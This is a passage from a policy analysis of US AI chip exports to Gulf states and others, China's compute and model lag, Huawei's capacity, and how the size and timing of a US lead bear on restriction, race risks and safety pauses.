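The table converts the main deals into H100-equivalents and compares them with the roughly 30 million that US designers are producing in 2026 and the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects from Huawei. The conversion assumes that every chip is a B300. Later chips will be more powerful, so the real figures for the deals could be higher.

| Deal | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of US-designed output in 2026 | Compared with Huawei's output in 2026 |
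|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42, November 2025 | 35,000 | 87,500 | 0.3% | 10% |
| Humain, November 2025 | 35,000 | 87,500 | 0.3% | 10% |
| UAE plan, each year | 500,000 | 1.25 million | 4.2% | 142% |
| Qatar, November 2026 | 300,000 | 750,000 | 2.5% | 85% |
| Israel, by 2030 | Over 200,000 | Over 500,000 | Over 1.7% | Over 57% |

American companies will use a large part of the chips going to the Gulf. Up to 200,000 of Qatar's chips will go into American-owned data centres, and the rest will go to QAI, a Qatari state company. In October Humain expanded its Nvidia order by up to 84 megawatts of equipment, including 50 for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If QAI receives 100,000 chips, the Qatari deal will divert less than 1% of the 2026 supply from American buyers.

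The planned data centres are also small by American standards. The Abu Dhabi campus and the three gigawatts that Humain wants by 2030 add up to eight gigawatts, less than half of what the United States is adding in 2026 alone. Egan worries that countries with cheap energy, plenty of capital and few regulatory obstacles could overtake the United States in AI computing power. The current plans are far too small for that, but the UAE rule would not stop G42 from buying more chips while its approval lasts.

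The security of data centres in the Gulf is a better reason for caution than the number of chips sent there. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute told the Wall Street Journal that being a good partner against Iran doesn't prove that the UAE can "keep a data center secure". Thieves might copy a valuable AI model stored there without taking any chips. The UAE also suffered the worst of Iran's retaliatory drone attacks, and a large data centre is an obvious target.

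### Would refused buyers turn to Huawei?

David Sacks argued in 2025 that countries that were denied American chips would turn to Huawei, which would then use its foreign sales to build a global rival to Nvidia. His best example was Malaysia, where a deputy minister announced in May 2025 that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend chips for a national AI project, though her office soon withdrew the statement.

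Even if Malaysia had gone ahead, its 3,000 Ascend 910Cs would have had the computing power of only about 900 B300s, less than 3% of what Washington approved for G42 six months later. Replacing Qatar's order would take almost a million 910Cs, roughly as many AI chips as Huawei is likely to ship in 2026. The UAE plans to import twice as much computing power in one year as Huawei would produce in all of 2026 in McGuire's median case. Huawei's chairman says the company can't meet demand even in China, so the Gulf states could not carry out their present plans with Huawei's chips.

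Sacks's argument is stronger for small customers. If Huawei exported a tenth of the million or so chips it is making this year, it could supply more than 30 projects the size of Malaysia's. A few thousand chips could run a government's AI services in a smaller country, and Beijing might give up that many chips at home to gain influence. Most of these governments would probably prefer Nvidia's chips, but they might not wait months for a licence.

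Refusing to sell American chips abroad can also help China, even if Huawei doesn't make the sale instead. Egan warns that relying too much on restrictions alienates allies and encourages other suppliers, and some close allies already want computing power that does not come from the United States. European or Gulf money could pay for alternatives to Nvidia, though these would probably still depend on TSMC for years.

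### What lasts after Huawei can export

A stronger version of the argument is that, although Huawei cannot replace American chips today, governments will spend the next few years choosing sites, signing power contracts, training engineers and writing software for particular hardware. If they do this with American companies, they may stay with those companies even when Huawei has chips to spare. If Washington keeps them waiting, they may keep open the option of buying from Huawei or design their systems to avoid American suppliers.

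CNAS compares this with 5G mobile networks. It argues that the United States pioneered the underlying technology but left worldwide deployment to Huawei, and that just beginning to undo this took years and billions of dollars. A mobile operator installs radio equipment at thousands of sites and keeps it for many years. New equipment has to work with the old, so an operator that bought its 4G network from Huawei had a strong reason to buy 5G from Huawei too.

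AI chips tie buyers to a supplier much less than 5G equipment does. They sit in a few buildings, and their owners replace them after several years. Anthropic uses both Google's and Nvidia's chips, so even a frontier company can work with more than one kind. CNAS itself says, when discussing sales to China, that "chips alone do not create lasting lock-in", and the same objection weakens its comparison with 5G.

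Rapid growth makes early purchases matter even less. If a country's purchases of AI compute grew 2.5-fold a year, the chips it bought in 2026 would make up under 2% of all the compute it had bought by the end of 2030. Any lasting advantage would have to come from the buildings, software and people.

Some of those ties could be strong. An American company that owns a data centre in Qatar can keep choosing American chips for it whatever Huawei offers. Government departments that have spent years building services on an American cloud would face the cost of moving them. But a state company that owns its building and runs widely available models could change supplier when it next replaced its chips. This suggests that supplying American-owned data centres and signing long service contracts preserve more influence than selling the same number of chips outright.

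### What the buyers want

American ownership is also the condition some recipients are most reluctant to accept. The UAE wants an economy less dependent on oil and a company of its own at the forefront of AI. Emirati officials have indicated that G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American investors, according to the Hindustan Times. But EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) describes how Emirati leaders face a hard choice between keeping control of the company and securing access to chips. Nobody outside government seems to know what the condition requires. G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake.

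Saudi Arabia wants to turn cheap electricity into an export industry. Humain needs customers to justify its spending. Its first foreign anchor customer, the cloud company Nebius, has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 megawatts at a planned campus on the Red Sea. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that Humain intends to use such contracts to raise outside money. A data centre with many foreign tenants needs reliable chip deliveries, and uncertainty over US export licences would make lenders more cautious.

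The November rule puts local companies in Southeast Asia and Brazil at a disadvantage. A Malaysian company has to apply for a licence to receive advanced chips, while an American competitor in the same city doesn't. This gives Washington more control over who uses the chips, but it also gives Malaysian companies a reason to consider Huawei. In 2025, Egan listed Brazil among the six countries that Washington should bring closer through AI partnerships.

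Israel has a different complaint. Nvidia's partners can still plan large data centres there, but Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for the "authorized" status that lets a foundry handle certain advanced chips without a licence, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Designers that BIS has not already approved individually face immediate disruption.

Recipients also fear that Washington could cut them off in a dispute. Egan suggests technical protections to keep their data private on American hardware, and easier access to finished AI services, so that fewer governments feel they need their own frontier computing power. The proposed Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to verify their location, could make smuggling and surprise inspections rarer, but it might also increase the fear of foreign control. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved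 the bill unanimously in March 2026.

### Two, five or ten years

How generous Washington should be with chip exports depends on how soon China can offer the same buyers an alternative. The table shows this for a large buyer like the UAE, using illustrative quantities rather than forecasts.

| Time until China can compete | Chips to export | Conditions | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | Up to 500,000 a year from 2027 | American ownership or operation, agreed before delivery | High |
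| Five years | 100,000 in 2027, rising to 500,000 a year by 2029 | Security checks before each new batch | Moderate |
| Ten years | No minimum, with US and allied orders first | Strict security rules that rarely change | Low |

If the US lead lasts only two years, Washington would have to approve large orders soon, because new sites take time to build. Work on the Saudi campus began in September 2026, and its first capacity is due in the last quarter of 2027. The threat to withhold later chips would lose its force by the end of 2028, so Washington would need conditions that don't depend on that threat. Exporting early would also be hardest on American buyers. If Nvidia's production grows 50% a year, as McGuire assumes, 500,000 chips will be 5% of it in 2027 and a smaller share in later years.

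A five-year window would let Washington wait for the shortage to ease. The same 500,000 chips would be about 2% of Nvidia's production in 2029 and 1% in 2031. Washington could start with smaller shipments, check how the recipient protected them, and increase the number each year. G42's approval allows a similar check because it expires after nine months, but that is too short for a company financing data centres that will run for a decade. Approving each batch for two years would be easier to plan around and would still give Washington several chances to stop.

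If the window lasted ten years, the fear of losing customers to Huawei would hardly justify exports, though profit, cheap electricity for American companies and good relations with allies would still be reasons to export. Washington could insist on very strict security, because large buyers would have no other supplier. But a government that faced harsh or unpredictable terms for ten years would have reason and time to fund an alternative. Stable rules would therefore matter more than in a two-year window.

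For large buyers, two years looks too short. Even if American output only doubled each year, China would have to increase its output sevenfold a year to reach 25% of US-designed output by then, enough to supply itself and export large numbers of chips. The fastest growth in the earlier catch-up table was fourfold.

Beijing could still decide to supply one important country earlier. If China's output keeps growing 1.8-fold a year, matching Qatar's order would take about a fifth of its 2028 production. That would be possible, but a heavy sacrifice while Chinese companies were short of chips.

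The five-year plan is the safest of the three, because Washington could speed it up if China progressed faster than expected. China would need far more high-bandwidth memory and advanced wafers before it could export chips on a large scale, and analysts would probably notice the new factories at least a year in advance. Selling too quickly would be much harder to correct, because Washington can't easily take back chips sold outright.

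Small buyers don't need to wait for any of this. Offering 50 countries 3,000 B300s each would take 150,000 chips, or little more than 1% of the computing power that US designers are producing in 2026. The American AI Exports Program would be a natural way to do it, if it had a reserved supply of chips and its customers could get licences quickly.

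## Does the lead matter more if powerful AI arrives soon?

Yes, because a temporary lead is worth most if the decisive progress in AI happens before the lead ends. If AI systems soon do much of the research behind better AI, a country that is a year ahead could use them to extend its lead. If progress is slower, China would get each new capability later, but it might be making enough chips of its own by the time the decisive progress happens.

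The AI Futures Project, which expects the United States to stay ahead, accepts both parts of this argument. It places the crucial period in 2027 and 2028, but agrees that China would be in a strong position if that period came in the 2030s. It thinks China could make significant numbers of AI chips in the early 2030s if the US enforces its controls as loosely as it does now, and in the late 2030s if enforcement is strict.

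### When powerful AI might arrive

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive differ by decades. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026 by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the AI Futures Project, gave medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an "automated coder", an AI that could do all of an AI company's programming. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records. In its June report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050.

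The 2050 figure uses the institute's demanding definition of AGI, which is AI that does better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The figure also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Half of 80% is 40%, so the experts gave AGI roughly a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

The forecasts therefore disagree partly because they are about different milestones. An automated coder could exist years before an AI that outperforms good lawyers and accountants, and it might be enough to speed up AI research. The US lead in chip output will very likely still be large in 2029 and may well last beyond 2032, so the US will probably still be ahead on both of the AI Futures dates. By 2050, China will likely have had its own EUV machines in factories for a decade or more.

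### A worked decision

Suppose Washington is deciding whether to restrict China's supply of AI chips. Let p be the chance that powerful AI arrives inside the window, L the benefit of restricting supply if it does, and C the harm of doing so if it doesn't. Restricting supply is worthwhile when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, so L must be more than (1 − p)/p times C. The values of p below are illustrative.

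| Chance that powerful AI arrives inside the window (p) | How large L must be |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | More than 9 times C |
| 0.3 | More than 2.3 times C |
| 0.5 | More than C |
| 0.7 | More than 0.43 times C |

Someone who expects an automated coder by mid-2030, counts that as powerful AI, and thinks the window will last until 2032 has a p above 0.5. For that person, restriction is worthwhile even if L is slightly smaller than C. Someone who finds the 2050 median more convincing might set p at 0.1, and would support restriction only if they believed L was more than nine times C.

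Supporters of restriction count the military and political value of being first as part of L. Anthropic cites its model Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone fixed the flaws.

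Opponents of the controls count lost sales, retaliation and lost cooperation in C. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay from 2025, estimates that the controls have cost chip companies hundreds of billions of dollars, and notes that China retaliated by restricting exports of rare earths and other minerals. It also counts the medical and environmental benefits that China would lose by having less AI. Those who think the controls speed up Chinese self-reliance would add that too. But Nvidia's lost sales add little to C while its chips are scarce.

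L should include only the difference the new controls make. If Chinese labs would be eight months behind without them and twelve months behind with them, L is the value of the extra four months. Some costs arise whether or not powerful AI comes soon. For example, if the controls made war over Taiwan more likely, that would lower L as well as raise C.

Washington can also revise the decision. If humans still do most AI research in 2029 and Chinese chip output is growing fast, p will be lower and the case for restriction weaker. The controls themselves, especially those on chipmaking machines, can raise p by making the window longer.

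### Do more chips mean better models?

L also depends on how much a lead in chips produces a lead in AI models. According to Anthropic, most of the improvement in AI over the past decade has come from using more compute. Astral Codex Ten estimates that ten times as much compute is worth a lead of one to two years. CFR reports that the compute used in frontier training runs has grown 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, runs become ten times as large in 1.6 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 4.2), which is within that range.

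The United States owns seven times as much computing power as China, which by the same formula should give it a lead of about 16 months. By most measurements, Chinese models are only four to eight months behind.

One reason for the difference is that a single lab trains each model, using only some of its country's chips. The AI Futures Project estimated that Google had about 15% of the world's advanced AI compute, OpenAI 5% to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. In its scenario, China has 15% of the world total and puts two-thirds of that, or 10% of the world total, into one national project, while the leading American company has 15% to 20%. China ends up only three to six months behind, although the United States has five times as much compute.

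The formula gives almost the same answer, 3.4 to 5.8 months for a compute advantage of 1.5 to 2 times. But Epoch AI now estimates that China has about 10% of the world's AI compute. If China gathered two-thirds of that for one project, the project would have less than 7% of the world's total, and the lag would be 7 to 9 months. China's best models are already roughly that close, even without concentrating the country's chips, so Chinese labs must be making up for their shortage in other ways too.

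Barath Harithas argues in a CSIS paper that concentrated computing power matters more than a country's total. He thinks China could keep pace even with American training clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 chips. He also expects China to hide its progress, for example by building data centres beside aluminium smelters, where their power use would not stand out. The United States might then learn of a major advance one to two years late.

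China already has a programme for pooling compute, the National Unified Computing Power Network. Harithas reports that its published target was 300 exaflops by 2025, equivalent to only 75,000 H100s at the 4 petaflops he assigns to each chip. He suspects that this small target may be deliberate misdirection. DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) describes a newer effort to get more work out of existing chips through national planning, local oversight and wider use of cloud services.

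Concentration can't work for long if training runs keep growing at the recent rate, as Harithas himself says. In December 2025, xAI's Colossus had the computing power of about 275,000 H100s. If a training run used all of it and runs then grew 4.2-fold a year for four years, a run of the same length would need 86 million H100-equivalents. If Chinese output grew 1.8-fold a year, China would by then have made about 14 million H100-equivalents since the start of 2026. Growth in training runs may well slow before 2029, but it would have to slow a great deal for China to keep up on domestic chips alone.

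### How far behind are Chinese models?

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. Epoch AI tracks American and Chinese models on an index that combines many tests. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports a much smaller gap, based on an analysis by Bloomberg Intelligence. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* also reports a much smaller gap. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* has the newest estimate, from late November.

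| Source | Comparison | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber skills only | 4 months |
| Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce | Kimi K3, released July 2026 | A couple of weeks |
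| The Business Times, October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the LiveBench test | 3% lower score |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese models in general | Could grow to 9 months |

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI also used tests that developers could not have prepared for. On one private test, which asks a model to rewrite programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, the scores were 90% and 96%. Top models all do well on the easier tests, which makes the gap look small. The 3% difference on LiveBench may understate the gap for the same reason.

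The measured gap also depends on timing, shrinking when a strong Chinese model appears and widening with the next American release. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index in July, leading Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute to write that China had caught up. By late November, Kimi K3's successor scored 47 on that index, compared with 65 for the leading American model. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, which may explain some of the new gap.

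Some widely quoted figures measure something narrower than the overall US lead over China. Tom's Hardware cites a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 as if it were general, but *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written by Barry for Epoch AI, covers only cyber skills. Another Epoch AI figure, an average gap of four months since January 2026, compares models that anyone can download with models that companies keep private. The best downloadable models are mostly Chinese, but this isn't a comparison between countries. According to The Decoder, Britain's AI Security Institute found downloadable models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025.

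Six to eight months seems the best estimate of China's overall lag in mid-2026, and the lag may have grown since. Tom's Hardware puts it at nine months, which it attributes to the new limits on renting chips abroad and to American labs' efforts to prevent copying. Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

### Could the lead grow to two years?

In May 2026, Anthropic used two scenarios for 2028 to illustrate its claim that a lead of 12 to 24 months is attainable. It expects AI systems with transformative effects in 2028.

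In the first scenario, Washington has stopped most smuggling, restricted access to foreign data centres, tightened controls on chipmaking machines and made copying harder. China doesn't match the capabilities that American labs release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second, those routes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China puts AI to use faster than the United States does. It also exports data centres built with older Chinese chips, which it can spare because the American chips it imports, smuggles and rents help meet demand at home.

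Anthropic has a commercial interest in this policy. It sells frontier AI models, Chinese labs compete with it at lower prices, and it accuses some of them of copying its products. The compute figures still give its claim some support. Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI industry, which is equivalent to a lead of 20 months by the formula above.

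But a ratio of seven to one should already produce a lead of 16 months, and the actual lead is about half that. If stricter controls changed only the ratio, and the actual lead were again about half of what the ratio predicts, it would be about ten months. To reach 12 to 24 months, Washington would also have to stop Chinese labs from learning from American models, which is harder to police than chip shipments.

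### Efficiency, copying and serving users

Chinese labs have worked hard to get more from each chip. Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution described their methods to a House committee in April. Many Chinese models activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text. DeepSeek has reduced the computing resources needed for attention, the step in which a model relates each word to the others, and other labs store parameters as 4-bit numbers. The results are competitive, and CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

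This doesn't show that Chinese labs are more efficient overall. American labs use similar methods, and the AI Futures Project points out that such ideas spread quickly through published papers, job changes and espionage. If everyone can train a given model with half the compute, the American advantage in compute is as large as before. But the same improvement helps China reach any fixed level of capability sooner, which matters if the danger comes from a particular ability, such as designing a weapon, rather than from being second.

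Talented researchers can make up for only some of the missing compute, because they need chips to test their ideas. In the AI Futures Project's model of AI research, a thousandfold increase in researchers as good as the best humans speeds up progress only 25-fold. The project estimates China's possible advantage in talent at two to four times, though this is uncertain. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites research that found 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 still did in 2025.

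Chinese labs also learn from stronger models by distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic says they use thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. Several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. Chan considers the practice serious but thinks it can improve a model only so much. Chan also points to original Chinese research that American specialists respect.

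Distillation would explain why Chinese models stay close behind without overtaking, since a lab can learn from a rival's model this way only after the rival releases it. If American labs kept their best models for internal use, as they might once those models were doing valuable research, Chinese labs would have less to copy. The lead could then grow when it mattered most, unless China stole the models. The AI Futures Project expects China to attempt this.

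Even a stolen model needs chips to run on. If the United States and China had equally good models and used the same fraction of their chips to run them, the United States could use its lead in compute to run about seven copies for every Chinese one. Those copies could serve customers, search for software flaws or do AI research. A large lead in chips would still be valuable if the lead in models disappeared. It would be most valuable if the copies were doing AI research, because both they and their experiments would need compute.

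### Is Beijing in the same race?

The case for restriction is weaker if Beijing isn't trying to reach AGI first. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and that AGI is not their goal. *Full Stack*, a 2025 RAND report by Chan, Smith and colleagues, describes state support for everything from chips to applications. President Xi Jinping similarly called for an "application-oriented approach" at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025, according to AEI.

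The Jamestown Foundation (2025) disagrees, arguing that Beijing wants both frontier breakthroughs and wide adoption. It traces AGI through Chinese policy documents from a research aim in 2017 to an explicit goal by 2025. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, openly say they are working towards AGI.

Chan notes that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The gap could mean that China has other priorities, or that it can't buy enough chips. Beijing could change its priorities within months if American labs made a breakthrough, but new chip factories would take years.

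An adoption strategy affects the decision mainly through p. If the benefits of AI come gradually from millions of ordinary uses, a lead of a few months in models matters little, and the country that puts AI to work fastest may gain more. China would have advantages there, especially in manufacturing and robotics. Astral Codex Ten argues that China's lead in robots and drones would matter much less if AI research sped up suddenly inside the window. China's strategy is therefore a good one unless powerful AI comes soon, which would make it risky.

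### Does seeking a lead make the race worse?

The Cairo Review argues that trying to win is the main danger. If both governments believe that the first to reach AGI will gain a decisive advantage, neither can safely let the other get there first. Neither will know exactly how close its rival is, and that uncertainty could lead one of them to attack data centres, or Beijing to move against Taiwan. The controls also make it harder to agree on safety rules, which can't work worldwide without China.

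The danger to Taiwan is the most serious part of this objection. American labs depend on chips made there, and Beijing has more reason to interrupt the supply if it believes those chips will be decisive, which puts the lead at most risk when it is most valuable. Forecasts that powerful AI will arrive soon raise p in the worked decision, but they also lower L if Beijing believes them.

Anthropic agrees that close races are dangerous but draws the opposite conclusion, that a large lead makes everyone safer. It argues that companies with a rival just behind them will release models sooner and test them less, and that governments will hesitate to regulate. Anthropic adds that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused when asked to develop working attacks in a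 technical test.

Neither side has shown what would happen under the other's policy. Because American labs also compete with each other, looser chip controls would not end the race, and a larger lead would not guarantee caution. Others besides Anthropic have a stake in this debate. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology investors and the foundations they fund helped persuade the Biden administration that it was in a race with China.

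### Spending the lead on safety

A lead can also let democracies slow down AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that they can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against slowing down.

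Ordinary safety rules would barely shorten the lead. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the rules under discussion in the United States would add 1% to 2% to the cost of training a model. That would reduce a tenfold advantage in compute to about 9.8-fold, shortening the lead by roughly five days. Large chip sales to China would shorten it far more.

If American labs were eight months ahead and paused for six, they would have two months left, assuming Chinese labs continued at the same speed. In practice, Chinese labs might slow down because they would have no new American models to learn from. American labs could also rebuild their lead after the pause while the United States still had a large advantage in compute. Once China has as many chips, American labs might never regain a lead they lost in a pause, so pausing would do the least harm to the US position while that compute advantage lasts.

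The window similarly affects agreements with China. Anthropic thinks talks on AI safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead, while The Cairo Review argues that pursuing such a lead prevents those talks. The AI Futures Project prefers an international agreement to a race, but favours strict controls if the race continues.

Limits on compute should be easier to verify while a few companies outside China make nearly all the advanced chips, since inspectors could start from those companies' sales records. Once China has its own supply, inspectors would also need access to Chinese factories. China may prefer to wait until then, so that an agreement doesn't lock in its disadvantage. The US could encourage it to sign earlier by offering a limited supply of chips in return for inspections, but that offer would have little appeal once China no longer needed the chips.
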